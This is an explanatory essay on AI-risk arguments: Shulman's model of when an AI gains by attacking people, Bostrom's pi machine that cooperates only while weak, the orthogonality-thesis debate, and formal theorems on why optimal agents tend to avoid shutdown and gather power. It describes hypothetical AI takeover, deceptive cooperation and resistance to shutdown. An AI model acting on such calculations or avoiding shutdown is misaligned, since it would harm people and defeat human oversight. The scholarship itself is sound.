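An agent can have a reason to do something and still not do it. Almost everyone could use more money and so has some reason to rob a bank, but few people do. The robbery might fail, honest work pays reasonably well, and most people think robbery is wrong. Bostrom's thesis is that many agents would benefit from resources, which doesn't settle whether they would take those resources from people.

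Shulman took up that question in a 2010 manuscript, *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*. On his account, the key factor is how the value an AI expects from cooperating compares with the value it expects from attacking, given that the attack might succeed or fail. Let C be the value of cooperation to the AI, S the value of a successful attack, F the value of a failed one, and p the chance of success. The AI does better by attacking if

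p × S + (1 − p) × F > C

If S is 100, F is 0 and C is 60, a machine should attack only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. Two of Shulman's suggestions for reducing the danger would narrow the gap between C and S. Designers could build machines whose demands people can satisfy with few resources. If such a machine gets 95 of a possible 100 by cooperating, it should attack only if its chance of success is above 95 per cent. People could also credibly commit to giving a potentially dangerous machine more of what it wants. Widening the gap would increase the danger. A machine that expects people to shut it down next week might get only 5 from cooperating, so it should attack even if its chance of success is only 6 per cent.

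These measures are most useful while the machine might lose. If it is so powerful that p is 0.999, an offer of 95 won't be enough. Cooperation would then have to be worth almost as much to it as conquest, either because it wants very little or because it cares about people. Hanson's deterrence scheme had the same limit.

Bostrom drew a related warning from instrumental convergence. A machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi may behave well as long as good behaviour gets it more digits. If its situation changes so that it expects more digits from destroying humanity, its behaviour will change at once, even though its goal has not. Years of cooperation would therefore be weak evidence about what it would do with more power.

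Goertzel doubted that the whole chain of reasoning led to a likely disaster. He had held the title of Director of Research at the Singularity Institute, though he said he had directed nothing there except OpenCog, an open-source AI project. In 2010 he described his own AI work on his blog, and several commenters told him that building such a system without a proof of its safety was as good as killing everyone. He replied in October with *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The "Scary Idea" was that advanced AI without a provably safe design, or something close to one, is highly likely to end the human race. Goertzel complained that he had never seen a clear argument for it, so he put one together from things he had heard and read:

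1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values may quickly drift to something with little respect for them.
3. An AI that reaches a certain level is fairly likely to improve itself extremely fast (a "hard takeoff"), and people would have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless its design is provably friendly, an AI that does this is highly likely to end up not respecting people's right to exist.

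He found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible, though he thought great intelligence might give a machine a sense of connection with the universe that would discourage it from crushing other minds. He thought human values were robust, because they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. He considered a hard takeoff possible, but very unlikely until some AI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress towards that level to be fairly gradual. He had no strong view on whether an apparently friendly AI would stay friendly through a takeoff, which he thought would depend on features of the AI that researchers could identify only by experimenting with early systems.

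Goertzel agreed that AI could in the worst case wipe out humanity, but he was right that showing a disaster to be possible doesn't show it to be likely. The commenters needed to show that it was likely, since they had said that building the system was equivalent to killing everyone. The institute's paper that year, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, set out to show only that people should take the risks seriously, which is much easier to defend.

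Goertzel's reconstruction leaves out Omohundro's argument, except for a remark in the first premise about machines willing to use people's molecules for their own ends. This is odd, because he had co-edited the volume in which Omohundro's paper appeared. The omission matters because the argument applies not only to a mind picked at random but also to a machine whose designers chose its goal carefully and left something out. Goertzel's point about values also doesn't address the whole worry. Human values may have survived centuries of change because humans held them throughout, and a machine that had learned them imperfectly might not preserve the same things.

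Goertzel proposed building artificial toddlers, robot maids and other early systems, studying their ethics and intelligence, and using the results to decide what to do next. This is sensible if progress is gradual and if weak systems behave like strong ones. Bostrom's pi machine is a problem for the second condition, since it would pass every test while it still needed people. Goertzel could reply that toddler-level systems would be too simple to behave well for strategic reasons, and that researchers could examine their inner workings as well as their behavior.

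Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, took up the dispute with Goertzel in January 2012. Their dialogue opened with points they agreed on, including that technology could prevent involuntary death. Goertzel had relied on that hope in 2010, when he wrote that anyone who avoided building beneficial AI because of speculative worries was "killing my grandma". He reasoned that advanced AI would surely be able to help cure human diseases, which is a claim about its capability.

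## 2010 to 2026: the orthogonality thesis and its critics

Goertzel suggested in 2010 that great intelligence might make a machine less inclined to crush other minds. In the same year, the philosopher David Chalmers set out the dispute behind such hopes. On Hume's view, a system could have any values at all, however intelligent and rational it is. Kant's view is that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant was right, and machines become more rational as they become more intelligent, an intelligence explosion would also make them morally better.

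If so, a later machine might reject its makers' values as irrational, which would leave the makers with less control, but it might adopt better values instead. Chalmers also saw several ways the hopeful inference from intelligence to morality could fail. A machine might be intelligent without being rational, or Kant might have meant a kind of rationality that already includes morality. Intelligence could also limit what a mind values without making it moral. Perhaps no great intellect could care about counting sand, but many could still care about conquest. Chalmers leaned towards Hume but was not certain.

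A post on the Oxford University Press blog (2015) called the Humean view reasonable for machines, because possible artificial minds vary much more than human ones. It would be odd, the post argued, if programs for fighting wars, exploiting stock markets and comforting lonely people all wanted the same things. It added that even if Kant was right, his view covers only rational agents with conscious goals and plans, and a machine might be superb at getting results without having such goals or plans.

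### Bostrom's thesis and its caveats

In the 2012 paper that introduced instrumental convergence, Bostrom named the Humean position the orthogonality thesis and worded it carefully. The thesis describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so a mind with "more or less any level of intelligence" might have "more or less any final goal". On a graph with intelligence along one axis and final goals along the other, a point can move along either axis without moving along the other. Bostrom claims that nearly every point on the graph is a possible mind.

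By "intelligence" he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A machine could have this skill to any degree even if its only goal was to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory for a complicated goal. A clever mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay clever for long. Bostrom also warned in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible. It doesn't follow that giving a superintelligence a particular goal would be easy, even for someone who already knew how to build one.

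### Four claims that go by one name

People who appeal to the thesis may have any of these claims in mind:

1. Minds that combine great intelligence with almost any final goal are possible.
2. People could build such minds, directly or with the help of other machines.
3. A superintelligence with one goal is as easy to build as a superintelligence with another.
4. People are likely to build superintelligences with strange or harmful goals.

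Bostrom's thesis is only the claim about possibility. He denied that all goals are equally easy to install, since he thought it would be easier to build a machine that counts sand than one with humanlike values. Yudkowsky's wiki entry *Orthogonality Thesis* describes a strong form that sounds like the claim about equal ease but differs from it. It holds that pursuing a goal intelligently is no harder than the goal itself makes it. If aliens credibly offered a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. The example shows that a pointless goal needn't make anyone think less well, but it doesn't show how to give a machine that goal.

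The question "why should it be good?" may be a reply to the claim that any superintelligence must be good. One possible counterexample is enough to refute that claim. If the claim is about machines that people might actually make, the counterexample has to be one that people could build. Bad goals do not have to be common in either case.

A forecast of disaster requires a claim about which goals a superintelligence is likely to have. Suppose engineers could install any of 1,000 goals, 990 of which would lead to disaster. If they choose at random, the chance of disaster is 99 per cent. If they aim for the ten safe goals and succeed nineteen times out of twenty, it is 5 per cent, even though the same 1,000 goals are possible in both cases.

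The forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses writers on AI risk of a "switcheroo" in which they defend the modest claim that hostile minds are possible, then write as if they had shown that such minds are likely. This is a fair complaint against anyone who expects disaster because of the thesis alone. But *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses the thesis more carefully, to say that skill at finding means to ends doesn't guarantee any particular final goal, such as human welfare. If most possible goals would also give an agent reason to do some dangerous thing, nobody should be extremely confident, before deploying the agent, that it won't. This argument needs separate support for its claim about most possible goals.

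A disaster could also happen if the orthogonality thesis were false. For example, if intelligence led every superintelligence to the same goal, and that goal was to turn all available matter into computers, people would die.

### The argument from Hume, and how to do without it

One argument for the thesis starts from Hume's claim that beliefs cannot move an agent to act without a desire. If Hume is right, greater intelligence doesn't by itself change an agent's final goals, so an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal.

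Kantians reject Hume's claim. The argument also has a gap, because showing that intelligence would never remove a goal does not show that a mind could have that goal in the first place.

Bostrom suggested three ways the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. First, some beliefs might motivate a machine but be outweighed by a stronger desire. For example, a machine could be motivated by its belief that killing is wrong, but still kill to make paperclips if its desire for them were a hundred times stronger. Second, a machine could be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate. Third, engineers might build a system that had nothing like human beliefs or desires but still steered the world towards whatever outcome they chose.

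The first suggestion won't persuade a Kantian, who will say that moral knowledge doesn't compete with desires on equal terms. The second is the most promising, and whether it works depends on how much a machine can lack and still count as intelligent. The third assumes that engineers could build the alien system with any goal they liked, which is most of what Bostrom needed to show.

Bostrom tested this with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures as most people do, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday, though when Tuesday comes he will mind the agony as much as anyone. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom answered that it might be, but the man could still be excellent at prediction and planning, and so highly intelligent in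 the sense the thesis requires. Similarly, a machine might lack whatever faculty lets a fully rational being grasp moral facts and still be very good at achieving its goals.

This makes the thesis easier to defend because it claims less. Someone who believes that a fully *rational* superintelligence would be moral can accept the thesis. But a machine that isn't fully rational in this sense could still be powerful enough to kill everyone.

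### Armstrong's constructions

Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) set aside the philosophy of motivation and tried to describe minds that would support the orthogonality thesis. He admitted that the thesis is false if taken literally, because it fails for two kinds of goals. Some refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as "I want to be much less efficient". Others are too unwieldy, such as a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down, or one that takes twenty years to consult. He excluded both kinds and argued in stages that the thesis holds for the rest.

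Armstrong began with ideal agents. AIXI, a mathematical model by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, describes an agent that collects as much reward as possible. It works for any reward its designer defines, so in theory the greatest possible intelligence can serve any goal that someone can measure. But no real computer can run AIXI. Armstrong therefore imagined giving an AIXI-like agent the task of designing a machine that could exist and would pursue some goal, G. If the agent succeeded, its design would describe a machine that could exist, even though the agent itself could not.

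Someone who denies the thesis must say that, for some goal G, an attempt to build a superintelligence with that goal would fail. Armstrong argues that they must also say that a human society with huge resources and a million years would fail, and that no training or evolution could produce such a machine. The thought experiment shows how much a denier has to explain, but it doesn't disprove these strong claims, because it assumes that the attempt succeeds, which is the point in dispute.

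Armstrong described several ways to give a machine of roughly human ability a chosen goal G. If a program keeps its goal in a separate component, a programmer can replace that component. Engineers who could copy a human mind could build a machine with any goal a human being has ever had, including those of saints, serial killers and conceptual artists. For stranger goals, he used the example of a person with a gun to his head, who will put great effort and ingenuity into a task he cares nothing about. Engineers could reproduce this in one system by combining a clever component whose main goal is to survive with a simple one that measures progress towards G and threatens to erase the clever one if there isn't enough.

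The hardest case is a superintelligence that people develop through a long process of improvement, because that process might favour some goals. Armstrong distinguished two ways this could happen. In what he called incompleteness, no superintelligence of human design could have goals from certain large categories. In what he called convergence, all such machines would end up with one of a small set of goals. Incompleteness would be enough to refute the thesis for machines that people could build, but people who expect a superintelligence to be moral usually have convergence in mind.

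He thought convergence very unlikely, because designers would try to prevent it. A gang of criminals who knew that clever machines tended to become honest would try everything to keep their own machine dishonest, and it would become honest only if every attempt failed. He also thought that much of the idea's appeal comes from its wording. It sounds plausible that all rational beings would follow the same morality, but the claim sounds ridiculous when reworded to say that all "superefficient algorithms" would carry out the same task.

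His best argument concerns an Oracle, a superintelligence that only gives accurate answers to questions. Suppose someone connects one to a much simpler program whose goal is to make paperclips. The program queries the Oracle for the number of paperclips each of three plans would produce, receives the answers 10, 500 and 40,000, and carries out the third plan. Together they would act as a superintelligent paperclip maker, even though nobody gave the Oracle that goal. A different program could use the same Oracle to find the plan that would save the most lives. If no superintelligence can have the goal of making paperclips, then either nobody can build an Oracle or something must prevent anyone from using its answers in this way.

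A defender of convergence could accept that and argue that any mind that knew enough to answer such questions would also care what people did with the answers, and would refuse some of them. This implies that accurate prediction is impossible without moral concern. Nobody has explained why it would be, given that a weather forecast is equally useful to a farmer and to an invading army.

Armstrong claimed that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on the goals of machines that people could build, but he didn't claim to have proved the thesis for them. He wrote that the first AIs would come from particular teams using particular methods, and that these teams would probably aim at a narrow part of the range of possible goals. For them, the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence alone won't give their AIs good goals.

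### Is it the same "intelligence" throughout?

All these arguments define intelligence as skill at reaching goals, but people ordinarily mean more by the word. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, cited psychological research in which laypeople associated intelligence with being careful and socially competent, and with not being dishonest or unreliable. To avoid these associations, they wrote "machine superoptimizer" instead of "superintelligence". They were answering people such as the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall, who had suggested that machines may be more moral than humans, partly because criminals tend to have low IQs. Muehlhauser and Helm replied that whatever explains this correlation in humans, such as their brains or their societies, needn't apply to a machine. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* reports that people do infer both moral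 competence and moral motivation from a machine's intelligence.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, used the ambiguity to argue against those who warn of disaster. They reconstructed the standard argument from two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They were willing to accept both premises, but not with the same meaning of "intelligence". The first premise requires *general* intelligence, like a human's but more of it, while the second is about merely *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find means to an end that someone has supplied. If the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

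Müller and Cannon illustrated the problem with an imaginary Go program called AlphaGo+++. Existing programs play Go far better than any human but endanger nobody, because they consider only the board. To be dangerous, AlphaGo+++ would have to consider more than that. In the usual story, it realises that it can't win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But it never realises that killing all humans is bad, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon asked why it would realise the first set of things and not the second. Humans can ask whether a game matters, they argued, so a machine that far exceeded humans in every respect should be able to as well.

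They considered two repairs to the standard argument. One is to say that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing for the machine to realise. The other is to say that the machine could see what is right but have no motive to do it. They thought that both would need a substantial defence, which nobody had given as part of the argument. They also allowed that they might be wrong, and that badly designed instrumental AI could do very great damage anyway.

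The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He granted that a superintelligent Go player could consider the statement "killing all humans has negative utility", but argued that considering a statement is different from accepting it. Intelligence includes the ability to reject false statements, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the statement is false. If it means something else, such as less pleasure and more suffering in the world, the machine can recognize that the statement is true and carry on anyway, because its only goal is to win at Go.

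This answers the charge that the line is arbitrary. The machine can have every thought on Müller and Cannon's list, and would need to understand ethics thoroughly to manipulate people well, but its goal determines which of these thoughts change what it does. It can even reflect on that goal, but it will ordinarily judge any replacement by the goal it already has, as Bostrom's physics machine did.

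Häggström agreed that there are exceptions. He imagined a paperclip maximiser held captive by a more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems and can read the maximiser's program. The captor orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip it can find, and if it obeys, the captor will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser works out that obeying leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, pointed out that such cases count against the thesis only if it is taken to mean that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in *every* environment. They are consistent with the weaker claim that for almost any such pair there is some environment where the two can go together.

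Müller and Cannon are right that humans revise their goals, and not only when threatened. Häggström thought people do this because they are confused about what their final goals are, and so try out one after another. But a machine might be just as confused, especially if its goals came from training and nobody, including the machine, could say exactly what they were.

*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) also separates two abilities that people often confuse: accepting a goal and optimising for it, which it calls intelligence, and asking whether the goal is worth pursuing, which it calls wisdom. On this account, a superintelligence would be wise only if its designers added wisdom separately. The distinction is useful, but the paper relies on orthogonality to show that wisdom is a separate property, so citing it as evidence for orthogonality would be circular.

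### If moral knowledge motivates

Häggström's reply assumes that "bad" has no meaning that would move every intelligent agent. Moral realism is the view that there are objective moral truths, which hold whatever anyone wants or believes. If they exist, a superintelligence might discover them, but Häggström showed that this alone wouldn't make it good. Three things would have to be true:

- There is an objectively true morality.
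- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what it is.
- Any such agent that knows what it is will act on it.

He called the combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and noted that philosophers dispute every part of it. His last condition is also stronger than the view usually called motivational internalism. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines internalism as the view that a sincere moral judgment necessarily brings *at least a minimal* motivation to act. An enormous desire for paperclips would outweigh a minimal motivation to spare people, so most internalists could accept Bostrom's suggestion about overriding desires.

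The best case for the second condition is in a forum post, *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*. A machine that could take over the world would know calculus and that there can't be a married bachelor. The post argues that if the machine can grasp these facts, which aren't part of nature in the way rocks are, it should be able to grasp moral facts too. The post also mentions that GPT-4, a language model from 2023, discusses morality as coherently as anything else, and adds that our ability to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser proves little.

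All of this supports the idea that a superintelligence would know what is right, but Bostrom had already granted that in 1998. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung makes the corresponding reply to Müller and Cannon that a superintelligence might have moral knowledge and still lack any instrumental reason to change its goals. The comparison with mathematics even supports his reply, because a machine that learns a theorem about prime numbers uses it only if it is useful. A realist has to explain why moral facts would be different.

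*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral realism is true and an AI is a "genuine moral agent", it will adopt the objective values whatever its designers want, and will depart from human values only where those are mistaken. Such an AI would reject values imposed by designers who treated it as a mere tool. The argument depends mostly on what "genuine moral agent" means. If it means an agent that acts on moral reasons, then such an AI will act on them by definition, but it remains an open question whether a superintelligence has to be this kind of agent.

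Even the whole Tall Order might not save anyone. Bostrom had considered that hedonistic utilitarianism, on which only pleasure and suffering matter, might be the true morality. A machine that acted on it would turn as much matter as it could into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains produce pleasure less efficiently, so the machine would convert them too. As a compromise, Bostrom proposed that people keep the Milky Way and the machine take all the other galaxies, but a machine bound to follow the true morality couldn't leave the Milky Way to people.

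Häggström conceded that his own defence was partly circular. He had said that a machine which abandoned paperclips for something worthier could never really have had paperclips as its final goal. This assumes that machines can have stable final goals of that kind, which may be impossible if the Tall Order is true. He doubted the Tall Order but thought that everyone should give it some probability. If someone puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent if the Tall Order is false and zero if it is true, and gives it a 30 per cent chance of being true, the overall risk is 7 per cent, which is still high enough to worry about.

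### Petersen's route from coherence to ethics

Steve Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tried to show that a superintelligence would probably be ethical without assuming that moral facts motivate anyone. He relied as far as he could on claims that Bostrom already accepted:

1. Programmers can't write out a complicated goal in advance. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that nobody will ever use because the paper and the people are gone.
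2. The machine must therefore learn what its final goal is.
3. It needs some standard for learning this. If the standard is another goal, that goal was the final one all along. Petersen's answer is that the standard is coherence, which means fitting the machine's beliefs, plans and possible goals together so that they support each other.
4. A coherent agent must make its plans fit those of its future selves.
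5. A program can copy, split and rewrite itself, so it can draw no sharp line between its future selves and other agents that carry on its project.
6. It can draw no sharp line looking backwards either. Its designers began the project, so their intentions help to settle what the goal is, and other people's goals connect to the designers' goals in the same way.

A machine that tried to reconcile all these goals would be doing something very like ethical reasoning. It would understand that people wanted paperclips to hold paper, and would make useful ones.

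Petersen defended the fourth step with the philosopher Sharon Street's version of Parfit's man. Her character, Hortense, doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, so she books an operation for a Tuesday and saves money on the anaesthetic. But she knows that on the day she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag her there. Petersen thought that a person in such conflict with herself was failing at planning, and not merely at some higher kind of rationality, so Bostrom couldn't dismiss the example as easily as he had.

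The backward step is much weaker. An agent has a reason to care what its successors want, because they will decide whether its project succeeds, but it has no similar reason to care what its predecessors wanted. Suppose a couple have a son so that someone will take over the farm. The son can know this and still become a dentist without being incoherent. Petersen would answer that a machine still working out its goal has no settled project to set against its makers' intentions. That may be true early on, but coherence doesn't require the machine to give those intentions any particular weight, and it could settle on a coherent goal that leaves them out. Petersen himself cited the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula whose aim is to maximise suffering.

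He pointed out another gap himself. A machine whose goal was simple enough to write down wouldn't have to learn it. If programmers could specify the alloy, shape and size of a paperclip exactly, and if that goal were enough for a superintelligence, "we would still be in serious trouble". He put the chance that superintelligences will automatically be "superethical" at about 30 per cent, which is roughly the chance that six independent steps are all right if each has an 82 per cent chance of being right. His argument is best read as a claim about probability, and it leaves a substantial chance of the machine that Bostrom feared.

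### Which goals would actually turn up?

Several recent critics also argue about what is likely. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. It argues that evolved intelligence always comes with values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is true of organisms, but Bostrom claimed only that other combinations of intelligence and values are possible, not that the two are separate in any actual animal. The paper's argument matters for forecasts if engineers produce machines by something like evolution. Even then, the values that helped a machine survive and flourish needn't include any concern for people.

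*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a forum post of April 2026, accepts that almost any combination of intelligence and goal could exist somewhere, but argues that where agents compete and improve themselves, goals that favour more intelligence and more options will tend to win. Hanson made a similar argument in 1998. Clemmensen replied that selection needs a population and that the first superintelligence might not have any rivals, an objection that also applies to the post. The post doesn't present its conclusion as good news. If all such agents drift towards one goal, it expects that goal to be the improvement of intelligence itself, rather than human morality or paperclips.

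Two other posts look for reassurance that is compatible with the orthogonality thesis. *Value convergence through rational inquiry* points out that a goal can refer to something the agent has yet to discover. Two machines that both want to do "whatever is truly good" may begin with different opinions and end up agreeing, if there is a fact to find. But somebody has to give them that goal, as Yudkowsky had found by 2000. *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis* argues that an agent must rank some things above others to pursue any goal. The post concedes that the final goal can remain arbitrary, and speculates that a machine weighing many moral problems would be slow to do anything radical. In 1996, Forste had expressed a similar hope about minds with many aims.

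The truth may also lie somewhere between Bostrom's thesis and the Tall Order. Häggström, following a suggestion by Armstrong, pictured the goal of a self-modifying machine as a point that moves through the space of possible goals until it comes to rest. It can rest almost anywhere if Bostrom is right, but only at the true morality if the Tall Order is true. There could instead be a few dozen resting places, each of which draws in machines that start near it. Designers would then have to find out which resting places were good for people and make sure the machine started close enough to one of them.

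## 2016 to 2026: attempts to prove that most goals favour power

Bostrom claimed in 2012 that certain means, such as resources and survival, would help an agent with "a wide range of final goals", but he did not say how wide. Several researchers have since tried to make this claim precise. They describe a simple machine in a simple world, consider the different goals it could have, and prove what it would do if it pursued them well. If most goals led such a machine to seek power, people would have some reason to expect power-seeking from a machine whose goal they didn't know.

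### Four possible endings

Most of this work borrows a model from reinforcement learning. The model has *states*, which are situations the machine can be in, and *actions*, which take it from one state to another. A *reward function*, which represents the machine's goal, gives each state a number. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and it is *optimal* if no other policy yields more total reward.

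Suppose a machine can go left or right. If it goes left, it switches off for good. If it goes right, it can spend the rest of its existence in a library, a workshop or a garden. Each of these four outcomes has a reward drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, such as random numbers between 0 and 1. Ties are practically impossible, so each outcome has a 1/4 chance of having the highest reward. The machine should go left only if shutdown has the highest reward, so going right is best with probability 3/4.

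If there are n places to go on the right, avoiding shutdown is best with probability n/(n + 1), which is 0.99 when n is 99. The tendency appears because most of the possible plans begin by going right, as three of the four do when there are three places. The machine doesn't need to dislike being off, and shutdown has an even chance of beating any single alternative, such as the library.

The result depends on how the person draws the rewards. If the designers add 1 to the number drawn for shutdown, its reward always lies between 1 and 2, and going right is never best. If the machine's goal instead doesn't distinguish between the library, the workshop and the garden, all three always have the same reward. That leaves only two numbers to compare, so going right is best with probability 1/2, no matter how many more rooms of the same kind are added.

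### Resources that pay for themselves

The first of these attempts, *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), models an agent in a universe divided into regions, rather than counting goals. At each step the agent acts in every region. Some actions require resources and some produce them. The agent adds up how much it values the final state of each region and chooses the plan with the highest total. The question is whether it will leave a region alone if people live there but the agent doesn't care about that region.

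The answer turns on what they called a "cheap lunch", a plan that borrows some resources, uses none of them up and produces new ones. Making solar panels takes energy, for example, but the panels eventually pay it back. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved three things about an agent that can get a cheap lunch in a region:

- If it doesn't care about the region, and the plan doesn't interfere with its best plan elsewhere, then at least one of its best overall plans takes resources there.
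- If those resources would also let it do better elsewhere than it could without them, all its best plans take them.
- This remains true if it cares about the region a little, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

Suppose the agent could lose at most 10 units of value in the region where people live, and the resources there would add 50 units elsewhere. Every optimal plan then takes something from that region. But a single solar panel in a desert would be enough to satisfy the theorem, so the theorem doesn't show that the agent takes everything in the region.

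One attempt used a toy world called the Bit Universe, where each region is a row of bits that can be 0, 1 or burnt. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It gains a unit of energy by burning a bit and uses one to change a 0 to a 1. If there are enough 0s elsewhere for it to change, it will burn all the bits in a region it doesn't care about, or all but one. If it does care about a region, it will change or burn nearly all the 0s there, so people who liked the original pattern lose it in either case.

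Benson-Tilsen and Soares also used the model to answer the physicist Frank Tipler, who had said that powerful machines would leave people alone because resources are so abundant. They replied that even if the asteroid belt has more resources, an agent has no reason to leave the Earth's alone unless taking them would use up more resources than it gained. In their model, the agent trades with people only while trade gains it more than force would. Clemmensen had made the same point in reply to Forste in 1996.

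They said that the theorems were not mathematically difficult and would seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. The third theorem is still useful because it gives the condition under which the agent leaves people alone, which is that it cares about them enough. The model doesn't show how many agents would care that much. It also assumes that the agent plans perfectly and stands outside the world it acts on, and the paper acknowledges that the model is poorly suited to working out when a more limited agent would behave this way.

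### A vote among reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, did try to prove something about most goals. They began by defining power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They took many possible reward functions, worked out how much reward a perfect agent could collect from a given state under each of them, and averaged the results. They wrote the measure in capitals:

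POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s. R(s), the reward for being in s, is subtracted because the agent can no longer change it. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards. If γ is 0.9, each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10 per cent. The fraction at the front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

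If every reward is drawn at random between 0 and 1, a machine that has shut down for good has a POWER of 1/2, because it gets the same reward for ever and the average draw is 1/2. A machine that can either stay where it is or move to a second state and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, because the better of two draws averages 2/3.

These figures depend on which reward functions go into the average. If the machine's designers knew that it wanted only to be off, shutdown would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore looked for a result that would hold whatever reward function they started from. They took a reward function, listed every way of rearranging its numbers among the states, and likened this to a vote among the rearrangements.

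In the example with four endings, suppose shutdown is worth 9 and the other three endings are worth 1, 2 and 3. There are 24 ways to assign these numbers to the four endings. Shutdown gets the 9 in six of them, and going right is best in the other eighteen. The split is the same for any four different numbers, even if a designer originally assigned them to make shutdown the best option. In the paper, "most reward functions" means a majority of the assignments counted in this way.

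The theorem also requires a symmetry in the world. The machine's options after one move must contain a copy of its options after the other. This means that swapping the labels on some pairs of states would turn everything the machine could do after going left into part of what it could do after going right. In the example, going left leaves only one option, staying in the same state for ever. Going right offers three options of that kind, so they include a copy of the one on the left. The theorem may not apply to a world with irregular random events, because such a world may contain no exact copies.

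The condition is easier to satisfy for an agent that maximises its average reward in the long run. Shutdown is one state that the agent can never leave, and it could usually end up in many others instead, so most reward functions make it best to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues illustrated this with the video game Pac-Man. In one position, the player dies by going left but can reach thousands of different endings by going another way. Under the same rules, most reward functions make it best not to go left, though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

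Some consequences of the theorems are not alarming. A robot in a room with a vase will tend not to break it immediately, because that would remove options. An agent with a γ of zero cares only about its next state, and if the rewards are independent draws it has no tendency to keep options open. Agents also do not always choose the move that leads to the most POWER. In one example, one move leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the second is best for two-thirds of the reward functions because the first is usually a detour.

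The definition also gives odd results for anyone who can't always choose the best action. A person choosing a lottery ticket could choose the winning one, but it would be strange to say he has the power to win. The paper acknowledges this and defines a second version of POWER that depends on what the agent knows how to do.

They conjectured that agents which care enough about the future tend to gather resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They didn't prove this, and they said that they did not yet understand when POWER-seeking would disempower anyone else. They also wrote that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent machines will seek power. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a less technical post about the work, describes the result as a regularity in optimal action across different goals. ("MDP" is short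 for Markov decision process, the technical name for the model.)

### Machines that are not optimal

Trained programs are rarely optimal, as the 2019 paper acknowledged. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Alexander Turner and one of his co-authors, Prasad Tadepalli, went further and said that a trained agent need not come even close to maximising reward. They asked how much of the earlier result would hold without assuming optimality.

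Turner and Tadepalli called a procedure that takes a setting and returns a choice retargetable if changing the setting can change the choice. One of their examples takes a number from 1 to 6 and picks A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. Five of its six settings lead to B, even though it isn't trying to achieve anything. A procedure that always picks A isn't retargetable. They proved that retargetable procedures pick from the larger set of outcomes under most settings. If A is dying in Pac-Man and B is everything the player can do by staying alive, a retargetable procedure stays alive under most settings.

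The theorem covers far more machines than the earlier one, but it describes them less fully. "Seeking power" now means ending up in the larger set under most settings, and a procedure can do that without wanting power or anything else. People also choose the settings of the machines they build, so an operator who wanted A in the numerical example would enter 1.

Turner raised a more basic doubt the same year in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that reward changes a program during training, but that the program needn't end up with reward as its goal. If he is right, reward functions can't be treated as the goals that trained machines might have, and a proof that most reward functions favour power can't be used directly to predict what those machines will do.

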